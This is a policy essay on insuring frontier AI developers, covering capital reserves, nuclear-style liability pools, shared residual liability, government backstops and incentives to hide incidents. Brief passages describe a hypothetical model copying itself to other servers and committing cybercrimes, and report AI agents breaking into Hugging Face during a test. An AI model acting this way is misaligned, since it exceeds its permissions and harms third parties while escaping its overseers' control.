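Accounting would also complicate a capital requirement. Anthropic recorded a $72.4bn loss in the first half of 2026 from changes in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. According to Hindustan Times, the main cause was a rise in the company's own valuation, which made the notes more valuable to their holders. A capital ratio copied from banking could therefore have fallen sharply because investors valued the company more highly.

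The hardest part is setting the risk weight. Regulators that let large banks use their own risk models require enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Suppose a developer faces one possible disaster, which would cost $100bn. The same standard would require no capital if the disaster's annual probability were 0.05% but the full $100bn if it were 0.2%, and no test available today can tell those two probabilities apart.

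A regulator could use a cruder measure of risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to estimate each developer's risk from inputs such as its computing power and AI revenue, much as the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, sets banks' fees by formula. The FDIC, however, can check its formula against hundreds of bank failures. Revenue also doesn't account for models that a company uses only internally, so the main model in the Hugging Face breach would have needed no reserve. Computing power would account for that model, but it wouldn't distinguish between careful and reckless developers of the same size.

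Measures of how a model behaves could distinguish between them, but developers can easily game some of these measures. If a model produces a million outputs and software can prove 10% of them correct, adding eight million simple sums raises the proven share to 90%. The model's reserve could then fall from the highest band to the lowest, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

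## Shared pools, levies after an incident and government backstops

Developers could also share the cost of each other's accidents, as US law requires nuclear power companies to do. If a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every large reactor in the country help pay the excess. Most plans for pooling AI liability borrow from this scheme.

### The Price-Anderson Act

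Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because it expected few companies to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. The Act limits what the industry can owe and makes sure money is available up to that limit. Congress has extended it several times, most recently to the end of 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

The owner of a large reactor must first buy private liability insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the required cover at $500m per site, which costs about $1.1m a year for a site with one reactor. American Nuclear Insurers, the insurance pool that sells this cover, describes the $500m as a lifetime limit, so it doesn't reset each year.

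If an accident costs more than $500m, the owners of all 95 covered reactors owe a payment called a retrospective premium. The Code of Federal Regulations limits this premium to $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident. Owners may also owe a 5% surcharge if claims and legal costs exceed the money available.

| Layer | Who pays | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Insurers of the damaged plant | | $0.50bn |
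| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors | 95 × $158.026m | $15.01bn |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% of $15.01bn | $0.75bn |
| Total | | | $16.26bn |

The owner of the damaged reactor owes the same retrospective premium as the owner of any other reactor. If an accident causes $10bn of harm, insurance pays $500m and each reactor's owner owes a ninety-fifth of the other $9.5bn, or $100m. The owner's main financial reason to avoid an accident is therefore the loss of its plant and the cost of cleaning up the site.

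Owners pay at most $24.714m per reactor a year, or about $2.3bn across the industry, so collecting the $9.5bn would take more than four years. To pay victims sooner, the commission can ask Congress for an advance or, if Congress approves, borrow from the Treasury. It would repay the money with interest as the premiums arrive.

Each owner must also prove every year that it could pay its share. It can use a letter of credit, government securities in escrow, or accounts showing that it could have enough cash within three months. If an owner still defaults, the commission can pay on its behalf, take a lien (a legal claim) on all its property and suspend its licence.

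After a severe release of radiation from a nuclear plant, victims have an easier case than under ordinary negligence law because the owner can't defend itself by arguing that it was careful. All ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, which avoids disputes over which policy applies.

The industry owes nothing beyond the $16.3bn limit. *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, commits Congress to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the damage, a compensation plan and ideas for funding it. Congress could spend taxpayers' money or impose a new tax on reactor owners, but a future Congress doesn't have to vote for either. In the meantime, payments to victims are capped at 15% of the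 limit, about $2.4bn, unless the court approves more. The final plan must reserve money for illnesses that appear later.

No accident has triggered the retrospective premiums. The insurance's largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost insurers about $71m, half of the private cover then available. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

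The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90bn of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three US reactors would be capped at $47.8bn, because operators would owe retrospective premiums separately for each reactor. Congress would have to provide the other $42bn or leave victims without full compensation.

### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

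Trout would apply much of this scheme to Critical AI Occurrences, the catastrophes and near misses described earlier. Liability would be strict, since developers are usually best placed to prevent the harm. It would also be exclusive, so in the earlier example of deleted patient records, the hospital could sue the model's developer but not the software firm or the outside evaluator. Three insurers then wouldn't each have to hold capital against the same accident. Trout and colleagues note that the developer could generally still try to recover money from a careless software firm.

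Compulsory insurance would deal with both developers unable to pay for the harm they cause and overconfident ones. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they hesitate least. Before anything goes wrong, they would have to pay a premium based on an outsider's estimate of the risk.

The cap is the most controversial part. Trout argues that premiums would be unaffordable without one, and that a company's assets already limit what it can pay. Victims could therefore collect more under a cap set well above those assets and backed by insurance. Trout also suggests that a cap much above $200bn would make developers scale back their work rather than take more care.

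A developer can still have a financial incentive to take precautions when its liability is capped. The $200m precaution in the first example halves a 1% yearly risk, so it is worth its cost at any cap above $40bn. But if a developer could cause $1tn of harm and its liability is capped at $200bn, halving the same risk is worth $5bn a year to society and only $1bn to the developer and its insurer. At a 1% risk, the cap also leaves victims or taxpayers with $8bn a year of expected harm. Critics of Price-Anderson object to its limit for the same reason and call it a subsidy. Supporters reply that it makes compensation more certain for victims than ordinary lawsuits would.

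That defence is weaker for the richest AI developers. Trout wrote in 2024, but Anthropic now has about $211bn in cash and short-term investments, counting the proceeds of its share sale. A $200bn cap would protect some of that money from victims' claims, which is the opposite of what Trout intended. A cap would have to rise with a developer's wealth to meet Trout's condition.

### The three-tier plan and the industry mutual

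*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, April 2025) proposed three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance, a pool run by the industry, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme losses. The eligibility rules could change with the technology. Stetler's pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, whereas the nuclear pool pays for accidents too large for private insurers. Insurers learn to price recurring losses most easily, so an AI pool would probably be more useful for larger ones. For example, if private cover stopped at $1bn and federal reinsurance began at $20bn, a pool could cover the $19bn in between.

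Trout and colleagues propose an industry mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, through which frontier developers would insure each other against catastrophes. It would be modeled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures nuclear plants against damage to their own sites. Trout and colleagues want ordinary insurers to contribute expertise but don't expect them to supply most of the money. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also wants a mutual to enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Dattani and Trout work for the same AI insurance startup.

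The mutual would be part of a coverage tower in which private money pays first and the government pays for losses above that. The layers and amounts in this table are invented.

| Layer | Losses covered | Pays for a $10bn incident | Pays for a $100bn incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own funds | First $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Private insurance | $1bn to $2bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Mutual | $2bn to $20bn | $8bn | $18bn |
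| Catastrophe bonds | $20bn to $25bn | Nothing | $5bn |
| Government | Above $25bn | Nothing | $75bn |

If five developers each paid $400m a year, the mutual would need nine years to save $18bn, ignoring claims and investment income. If an incident happened at the end of the third year, the fund would hold only $6bn, and the mutual would need reinsurance, loans or retrospective premiums from its members to cover the rest.

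Pooling saves money when accidents are independent. If each of the five developers has a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, two of them will have one in the same year only about once in 1,000 years. One shared $18bn fund would then nearly always be enough, and without it each developer would need its own. But catastrophes might not be independent, because developers copy each other's training methods and buy chips from the same suppliers, and one group of hackers could steal models from several of them. If all five had a catastrophe at once, the fund would need $90bn. Each developer would also owe far more than each member of the nuclear scheme, which can spread a $9.5bn bill over 95 reactors at $100m each. Split among five developers, the same bill would be $1.9bn each.

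Developers might not form a mutual on their own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that the government encourage them to do so while threatening to create a joint underwriting association, through which it would force insurers to offer the cover together. The paper also warns that the largest developers would insure themselves if the law accepted captives, which are insurers owned by a single developer.

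### When rivals pay the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer can't pay all the damages it owes for a disaster, the other developers should owe the rest, whether or not they have formed a mutual. US states have a similar arrangement for insurers. When an insurer becomes insolvent, the surviving insurers contribute to a guaranty fund that pays its customers' claims.

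Suppose developer E causes $100bn of harm and can pay only $20bn. Its four rivals must pay the other $80bn, which the law could divide among them in several ways.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $400bn | $250bn | $100bn | $50bn |
| Share of the four rivals' computing power | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| Own yearly chance of a disaster | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Bill if divided equally | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn | $20bn |
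| Bill if divided by assets | $40bn | $25bn | $10bn | $5bn |
| Bill if divided by computing power | $24bn | $40bn | $12bn | $4bn |
| Bill if divided by risk | $10bn | $20bn | $10bn | $40bn |

Splitting the bill equally is simple but takes 40% of developer D's assets and only 5% of developer A's. Splitting it in proportion to assets takes 10% from each rival, so victims are more likely to be paid, but a developer gains nothing by being careful.

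Friedman prefers to divide the bill in proportion to risk. If D halved its chance of a disaster, its share would fall from $40bn to $26.7bn. E has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, so this would save D an expected $133m a year. But D is the poorest of the four rivals, and even the reduced share would take more than half its assets.

Regulators can't observe the true chances in the table, so Friedman would use a formula like the one described earlier for reserves and add the number of parameters in a developer's models as an input. If bills depended only on computing power, D would get the smallest one, even though it is the most dangerous of the four.

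The disaster that triggers the bill could also leave developers unable to pay it. If it cut every rival's assets by 60%, D would have only $20bn to pay its $40bn share. Passing D's shortfall on to A, B and C could push another developer into financial trouble. To limit this danger, Friedman's rule would need safeguards like those in the nuclear scheme, which checks in advance that owners can pay and lets the government cover a default.

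Friedman's simplest option for preventing moral hazard is to make rivals pay only after E has exhausted its own money. He admits E's failure could interrupt important safety research or let a less scrupulous company acquire its technology. He therefore also considers having rivals start paying at a fixed threshold, at a percentage of E's ability to pay, or when a regulator decides, and suggests that E could repay them over time. An exception for valuable developers would be hard to control, because any developer in trouble could claim to be close to a safety breakthrough. Waiting for E to run out of money would also delay compensation, perhaps until the end of a bankruptcy case. Price-Anderson avoids this delay by requiring retrospective premiums as soon as claims seem likely to exceed the primary insurance.

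Friedman's rule applies only after a court has found E liable, so it would do little for victims who couldn't prove their case. Combining it with Trout's strict liability would remove only the need to prove fault.

### Free riders and cartels

Shared liability gives rivals a reason to pay for E's safety. The $200m precaution would save E only $100m a year, but it would save the other four $400m between them (0.5% of $80bn). If those four share the liability equally, each saves $100m, which is less than the precaution costs, so none of them would buy it for E on its own. Each would rather let the others pay, unless they agree to split the cost.

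Some developers might be outside the pool, such as foreign companies and companies that release free models and have few assets. They could still benefit from the safety research that members pay for. If one of their models caused a disaster, members would owe nothing under the pool's rules, and victims might have nobody to collect from.

Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal, but would add an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Members could, however, use the exemption to coordinate release dates or write standards that only they can meet. A startup worth $5bn could not pay a $2bn joining fee that a developer worth $1tn could afford.

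Trout suggests regulating premiums, or having a mutual compete with the insurers' pool, as happens for some nuclear cover. Even if a few companies will dominate AI anyway, as scholars cited by Trout expect, that is a poor reason to make entry harder. A narrower exemption could let members share incident data and test methods but not discuss prices or release dates. Any developer that met published standards could have a right to join.

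### A government insurer with fees set by survey

For harms too large for private insurance, Trout proposes that the government insure developers directly. Every developer that trained a model above a certain level of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run. For a single disaster scenario, a risk-based fee would be

fee = chance that the model causes the disaster × harm.

The developer of a model with a 0.01% chance of causing $50tn of harm would pay a fee of $5bn, and halving the chance would save it $2.5bn. This gives the developer an incentive to reduce the risk whether or not the government could ever pay the victims. Trout accepts that the fee can be seen as a tax. The scheme depends heavily on the estimated chance of harm, since the fee should be $500m if the true chance is 0.001% and $50bn if it is 0.1%.

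The older indemnity fees for nuclear reactors are a poor model because the government based them on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more safely. Trout would instead have an agency estimate the harm in each scenario and take the scenario's probability from a regular survey of experts. Most of the experts would be independent, but some would work for the developers.

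To encourage honest estimates, Trout would score the answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. As explained earlier, it rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. The score for an answer is

ln(share of experts who gave it ÷ share that experts predicted on average),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is the geometric mean. Experts also earn a separate score for predicting the others' answers accurately.

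Suppose the survey asks whether a model's chance of causing a disaster is above 1%. If it is, 60% of experts will have found worrying evidence, compared with 20% if it isn't. Before looking at the evidence, experts consider both possibilities equally likely.

An expert who finds worrying evidence now thinks there is a 75% chance that the risk is above 1%, and expects 50% of the experts to have found similar evidence (75% of 60% plus 25% of 20%). An expert who finds none expects only 33%. The average prediction therefore lies between 33% and 50%, while the true share will be either 60% or 20%. The worried expert thinks 60% is more likely, so expects "above 1%" to be surprisingly common. The expert who found nothing worrying expects the opposite. If everyone else answers honestly, these are the average scores each can expect:

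| What the expert found | Answers "above 1%" | Answers "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying evidence | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No worrying evidence | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both experts do best by answering honestly, but a developer also cares about its fee. Suppose 100 experts answer, the agency treats "above 1%" as 2% and "below 1%" as 0.1%, and the disaster would cost $100bn. A developer whose honest answer is "above 1%" could switch to "below 1%", which would lower the average estimate by 0.019 percentage points and its own fee by $19m. Its score would fall by 0.30 points, so it would do better by answering honestly only if each point were worth more than about $62m to it.

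Trout would either greatly increase the rewards or ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. Ignoring the answer would also discourage developers from agreeing to answer low, since each could raise its rivals' fees by breaking the agreement. But the chance to raise rivals' fees could also lead developers to exaggerate the risk. Trout would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. Independent experts can have conflicts of interest too, because many AI researchers have worked for a developer or hope to.

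The method also fails if everyone knows in advance how the experts will answer. If a recent poll showed that 60% of experts would choose "above 1%", everyone would predict 60%. Both answers would then score zero, so the method wouldn't reward honesty. Trout would bar participants from running their own polls just before the survey, but this wouldn't stop a newspaper from publishing one.

Honest experts can still all be wrong. Trout says the existing studies fit the theory but that the method needs more tests.

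Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula that gives more to projects with several backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1m each, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16m, so the government adds $12m. If one developer gives the whole $4m, the government adds nothing. The matching makes free riding less attractive, although developers could cheat by agreeing to back each other's projects.

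### How a backstop reopened terrorism insurance

Before 11 September 2001, US insurers covered terrorism without charging separately for it. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks cost about $150bn in 2026 money, of which $56bn was direct loss of life and property. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Many bank loans required borrowers to be insured, so major construction projects stopped and airlines had to ground their planes.

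In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the government to sharing large losses. Under the 2019 renewal, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance covered. The government then pays 80% of the rest, but only if losses across the industry exceed $200m. The programme covers no more than $100bn in a year. An insurer with $1bn of those premiums and $2bn of terrorism claims would pay $200m plus a fifth of the remaining $1.8bn, a total of $560m.

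The programme made the worst losses insurers faced much smaller and easier to calculate. Trout and colleagues credit it with giving insurers the confidence to return, although the absence of another attack on that scale must also have helped. The government paid no claims in the programme's first two decades.

Some industry officials want the US government to provide a backstop for AI liability, according to Hindustan Times. CSIS describes insurers as regulating AI by withdrawing from it, much as they withdrew from terrorism. But terrorism insurance existed before 2001, whereas nobody has ever sold AI developers $100bn of cover. A backstop could help insurers offer more cover, but they would still lack risk models and claims records.

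The terrorism programme is also a poor guide to pricing an AI backstop. Insurers pay nothing in advance, although the Treasury can recover money from policyholders through later surcharges. Trout and colleagues call the programme a subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. Moral hazard would be greater with AI because the companies covered would control the technology that causes the harm. The government could demand premiums, security measures and disclosure in exchange for an AI backstop.

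A government would have more time to negotiate the terms of a backstop before a disaster than after one. But Leung and colleagues think a backstop has the weakest political support of the options they compare, because no AI event has yet forced governments to act.

### Harms too large for any payer

Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16tn. If an AI-assisted pandemic cost as much, all the assets of the five developers in the earlier example would pay for about 5% of it, and the Price-Anderson limit would cover 0.1%. The government could borrow much more, but the taxpayers who repaid the debt would mostly be the people who had suffered the losses. Borrowing would still spread the cost over decades and let the government direct money to those hit hardest.

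No fund could compensate anyone for human extinction, and Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay the damages either. Financial incentives can address that risk only if developers pay in advance, for example through a fee on each training run.

A national backstop might also exclude victims abroad. An international treaty supplements national schemes for nuclear accidents, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it would add at most about $57m for an accident in the United States. A reactor accident does most of its damage in the surrounding region, whereas a failure of an American AI model could close hospitals in Australia and Europe on the same day. Governments there would have to negotiate a share of the US backstop or pay for the damage themselves.

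## Effects on developers' safety and disclosure

Cover against a disaster can make the disaster more likely, because an insured developer has less reason to be careful. This effect, called moral hazard, can grow with the size of the cover. A legal duty to buy cover does not reduce moral hazard, but it stops adverse selection, in which the riskiest developers buy the most cover.

In some insurance markets, anxious people buy cover and are also careful, while overconfident people go without. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, it is unclear whether companies behave this way. If AI developers do, voluntary insurance would not reach the overconfident ones, which most need an outsider's view of their risks.

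An insurer can offset moral hazard by making its customers safer. Suppose an uninsured developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10bn of harm, so the expected harm is $100m a year. Once insured, it takes less care, and the chance rises to 1.3%. If the insurer requires safeguards that bring the chance down to 0.8%, expected harm falls to $80m a year. If the safeguards only bring it down to 1.1%, expected harm is $110m, and the public would have been safer had the developer stayed uninsured.

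### How cover can improve conduct

An insurer can charge careful developers less, provided it can tell which developers are careful. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers will price AI coverage in a way that encourages safety (*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, 2025). An insurer that can't judge safeguards can still base premiums on revenue or computing power. A developer can then lower its premium by doing less, but not by doing the same work more safely.

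To require a safeguard as a condition of cover, an insurer only has to know that it helps, not how much it is worth. Cyber insurers' worries about losses helped make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard practice, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against hidden instructions in emails and web pages. However, the developer might do only what the condition literally requires.

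Inspection helps insurers set both prices and conditions. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants, and it adds a surcharge for plants they rate poorly. Cyber insurers used to rely on long yearly questionnaires, but many now scan their customers' systems continuously. An AI insurer could also test a model by attacking it, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a reactor.

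Insurers can also pay for research that no single developer wants to fund. A developer bears the whole cost of a safety discovery, but its rivals can copy the result. Liability alone doesn't solve this problem, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in a blog post. An insurer that covers every developer would benefit from fewer accidents at each one. But it would have little reason to fund an entirely new way of building AI, because that wouldn't reduce claims on the systems it already covers.

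The people who would pay for an accident can also monitor one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators. The industry's mutual insurer now requires membership and uses the inspections to set premiums. The institute once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Bond investors are weaker monitors, because a fund with 1% of its money in an AI bond is unlikely to hire engineers to inspect the developer and can sell the bond if it becomes worried.

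### Why developers may take too little care

Insurance can improve developers' conduct only where that conduct would otherwise be poor. Trout's article therefore starts with developers' incentives before they buy cover, then considers whether insurers would work hard enough to correct those incentives.

Even without insurers, developers have a reason to fix many failures, such as chatbots inventing facts, because those failures lose them customers. Customers put much less pressure on developers to prevent rare harm to outsiders. In December 2025, Trout gave the example of a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

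| Problem | Why care is too low | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Race for market share | New abilities win customers sooner than work on rare disasters does | Set a minimum standard for every competitor |
| Research that rivals can copy | Each developer waits for others to pay | Fund it on behalf of all |
| Shared reputation | One disaster would hurt the whole industry, but each developer saves by cutting its own precautions | Organise mutual checks |
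| Overconfidence | The developer that most underestimates the danger may move fastest | Charge for the risk as an outsider sees it |
| Expected government help | Taxpayers may rescue the developer or its victims | Take on some of the emergency costs |
| Too few assets to pay damages | The developer can't lose more than it has | Charge smaller developers in advance |

The article's evidence that safety research is neglected includes a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted it to have more or much more priority. The survey shows that many experts hold this view, but not how much research would be enough.

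Fear of failing can make a firm more careful or less. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, a firm that mainly fears being bankrupted by lawsuits may take more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears running out of money takes too little, because every dollar it spends on care makes the money run out sooner. Trout puts AI startups in the second group. Anthropic's share sale has since made it much richer, but its computing contracts still give it reason to worry about disappointing revenue.

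Trout had earlier treated the judgment-proof problem as the main one, and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. Trout takes about $20bn as the most cover a company can buy commercially, and assumes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep that sum in cash. This assumption rests on intuition, and it doesn't settle what happens above $20bn. For harm that would exceed a company's assets and any plausible policy, Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

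### When insurers make the effort

Insurers put more work into a few large customers than into many small ones. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100m get disproportionate attention. An insurer also works harder when a single loss could ruin it, because it can't learn the risk by selling a little cover and waiting for claims. Specialist insurers and mutuals have the best records. A mutual's customers own it, so they keep the savings from any accident it prevents.

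Competition between insurers can discourage them from paying for prevention. If one insurer pays to make a developer safer, a rival can offer that developer a lower premium the following year. A sole insurer for the whole industry keeps the benefit, but it can also limit negligence claims by keeping normal industry practice undemanding, because courts often compare a defendant's conduct with that practice.

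Trout prefers strict liability partly because a developer would then pay for harm it caused regardless of what its rivals did. According to an abstract on LexBlog, the law professor Mark Geistfeld objects that strict liability could be expensive, because many victims already have health or other insurance for the same injuries and customers would pay for the duplicate cover through higher prices. The objection is weaker for a disaster whose losses exceed the limits of victims' own policies or fall under their exclusions.

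Frontier AI meets some of the conditions under which insurers try to improve their clients' safety, since it has few developers and very large possible losses. But the technology changes quickly, courts have decided few relevant cases, and criminals adapt to whatever safeguards insurers demand. Claims may also arrive years after the mistake, when a higher premium can no longer influence the people who made it.

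Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot to prevent rare disasters that harm outsiders, but much less to prevent ordinary product failures. Trout doesn't expect insurance to have this effect without government intervention. Trout expects an industry mutual to help the most and a captive insurer to correct almost none of the problems in the table. The article doesn't estimate how many incidents insurance would prevent.

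### The record in other industries

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) gives a shorter and more hopeful account of the history. The article includes more of the failures.

| Case | What insurers did | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Factory work | Sent inspectors and safety engineers after the law made employers liable in the 1910s | Injury rates fell 50% between 1926 and 1945 |
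| Car design | Funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags | Contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century |
| Monitored driving | Tracked volunteers in return for possible discounts | Volunteers became 30% safer |
| Ordinary car insurance | Paid for accidents | One study found strong evidence of moral hazard |
| Catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills | Covered the liability | Harm appears to have fallen |
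| Frequent, small pollution | Covered the liability | A weak benefit at best, and sometimes more pollution |
| Directors' misconduct | Often did little to limit it | No clear benefit |
| Workplace discrimination | Coached employers mainly on how to avoid being sued | No clear benefit |

The successes also had other causes. Roads, seat belts and medicine improved while insurers were rating cars, and factories bought better machines. The drivers who volunteered for monitoring were already safer than average, so a developer that accepts inspectors only because the law requires it may respond differently than they did.

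Nuclear power is the closest precedent but the hardest to interpret. Trout says that serious safety incidents at US plants have fallen more than tenfold, and credits insurers with much of the decline. But federal regulators and the industry's own institute were pushing for the same improvements. The reactor at Three Mile Island also had liability insurance when it melted down.

Nuclear insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor, while a government-commissioned report estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 study found that the insurers' figure was closer to the actual risk. But one in 400 would mean an accident about every four years across today's 95 US reactors, and no US commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, so either the plants became much safer or the insurers' figure was also wrong.

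Insurers have done worst with dangers they had not thought of. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, but business interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. An AI insurer would probably do better against a cyberattack that its scenarios include than against a failure nobody has described.

### Who makes the optimistic case

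The people who expect most from AI insurance often work in it. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that helps insurers price AI risk and provides dedicated cover. Trout finished the research for the December article before joining, and AIUC didn't fund it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* makes the case for AI insurance to a general audience. Trout wrote it with AIUC's co-founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, while a consultant to the company. They start with the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped to found in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. They also admit that insurers lack good risk models for frontier AI, a gap AIUC hopes to fill.

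Some writers without an obvious stake in selling policies support parts of the argument. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough safety records reduce a careful developer's liability and make insurance easier to get. They draw on a study of nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers largely agreed. The comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) also say that insurance can reward safety, but warn that it probably won't work without liability. An insurer has no claims to prevent if nobody can make the developer pay for harm.

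### When hiding an incident is cheaper

Liability insurers lose money when a customer has to pay damages, not whenever the customer does harm, so hiding evidence can save them as much as preventing the accident. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

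A developer faces a similar choice when an incident would cost it money. Let C be the cost of reporting the incident, P the penalty for hiding it, and d the chance that someone finds out. A developer that reports pays C. One that hides the incident pays C + P if caught and nothing otherwise, or d·(C + P) on average. Reporting is cheaper only if

d·P > (1 − d)·C.

The left side is the expected penalty, and the right side is what the developer expects to save by not reporting. Suppose reporting would cost the developer $500m of its own collateral.

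| Chance that someone finds out | Penalty needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|
| 10% | $4.5bn |
| 30% | $1.17bn |
| 50% | $500m |
| 90% | $56m |

SB 53 limits penalties to $1m (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). With $500m at stake, that penalty would deter a developer from concealment only if the chance of discovery were above 99.8%. If the chance were 30%, and the contract expired before anyone found out and the developer kept its collateral, the penalty would have to be $1.67bn.

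How much a developer loses by reporting an incident depends on the instrument. With a catastrophe bond, investors' money helps cover the developer's claims, so the developer has a reason to report an expensive incident, although its next bond will cost more. With collateral, or with shares issued to victims, the developer's owners bear the loss. Forfeited pay creates the most direct conflict of interest, because the executives who decide whether to report would lose their own money.

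For the largest developers, the instrument may add little to the existing temptation to conceal an incident. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost its owners about $11bn at the valuation of its share sale, far more than $500m of collateral. A smaller private company has no daily share price, so the payout could easily be its largest loss from disclosing an incident.

Developers disclosed incidents in 2026, including the Medicare breach. But there is no sign that any of these disclosures triggered a payout, so they are weak evidence of what developers would do if disclosing an incident could trigger one.

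A developer can also avoid learning about problems by not looking for them. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima. Penalties for hiding incidents don't solve this, because the developer doesn't know about the incidents it fails to report. Outsiders would need the right to search its logs routinely, even when nobody has reported an incident.

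### Making reporting cheaper

Outside evaluators and employees who feel safe to speak both make hidden incidents more likely to be discovered. Suppose evaluators would find 60% of these incidents and employees would independently reveal 30%. Together they would expose 72%, and the penalty needed to protect the $500m of collateral would fall from $1.17bn with employees alone to $194m. Evaluators can only achieve this if they see the developer's internal work and the developer can't dismiss them for reporting what they find. Their independence also needs checking. Dattani, for example, sat on the board of the evaluator METR while running a company that would benefit from more demand for AI insurance.

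SB 53 protects whistleblowers, which Trout counts as progress, but employees can still lose money by speaking up. An employee with $10m of the developer's shares would lose $2m if the news cut the share price by 20%. A reward paid from the developer's penalty could make up for that loss, though it might also attract weak accusations.

The contract could instead charge less for an early report. With a 30% chance of discovery and a $100m penalty, hiding the incident in the example costs the developer an average of $180m. Reporting would cost less than that only if the discount on the $500m were more than $320m. If the $500m was meant for victims, they would bear the discount unless somebody else made up the difference. Reducing a fine or a future premium would be fairer.

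The charge for near misses could be zero. Insurers would then get the records they lack, and developers could learn from each other's mistakes. But an earlier example used a $5bn charge for each near miss to make a developer pay for disasters that it couldn't afford. A contract could waive that charge for near misses that the developer reports promptly and keep it for those that an outsider discovers. With a 30% chance of discovery, hiding a near miss would cost $1.5bn on average, while reporting it would cost nothing. If every developer reported promptly, however, the charge would raise no money, so developers would no longer pay for the risk of disaster.

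A report that is free to file can still cost the developer money later. The insurer could use it to raise next year's premium, but an insurer that doesn't would be ignoring some of its best evidence. One compromise is to base the premium on whether the developer fixed the problem. Lawyers for future victims could also use the report to prove that the developer knew of the danger. That threat is useful against a developer that records near misses and does nothing about them, but it could make a careful developer reluctant to write anything down.

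### Whether the price matters in a race

The $500m catastrophe bond in the earlier example would cost $60m a year, which Anthropic earns in about eight hours. If releasing a model a month early raised Anthropic's revenue by 10% for that month, the company would gain roughly $570m. A better score on the proposed Catastrophic Risk Index might save it $20m on the bond, which is far too little to make it wait.

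Larger cover would have more influence. If the premium were four times the expected loss, insuring $100bn against an incident with a 1% yearly chance would cost $4bn a year, about 6% of Anthropic's revenue. A safeguard that halved the risk would save $2bn a year. But Trout reports that insurers would probably stop offering catastrophic AI cover at limits much above $500m.

Trout argues that insurance would slow the race between AI developers even if insurers can't judge developers' safeguards. A crude premium that rises with the amount of computing or the number of users would still make a developer pay now for some of the harm it might do later. This is right in principle, but the premium would slow developers only if it were a substantial share of the profit from moving faster.

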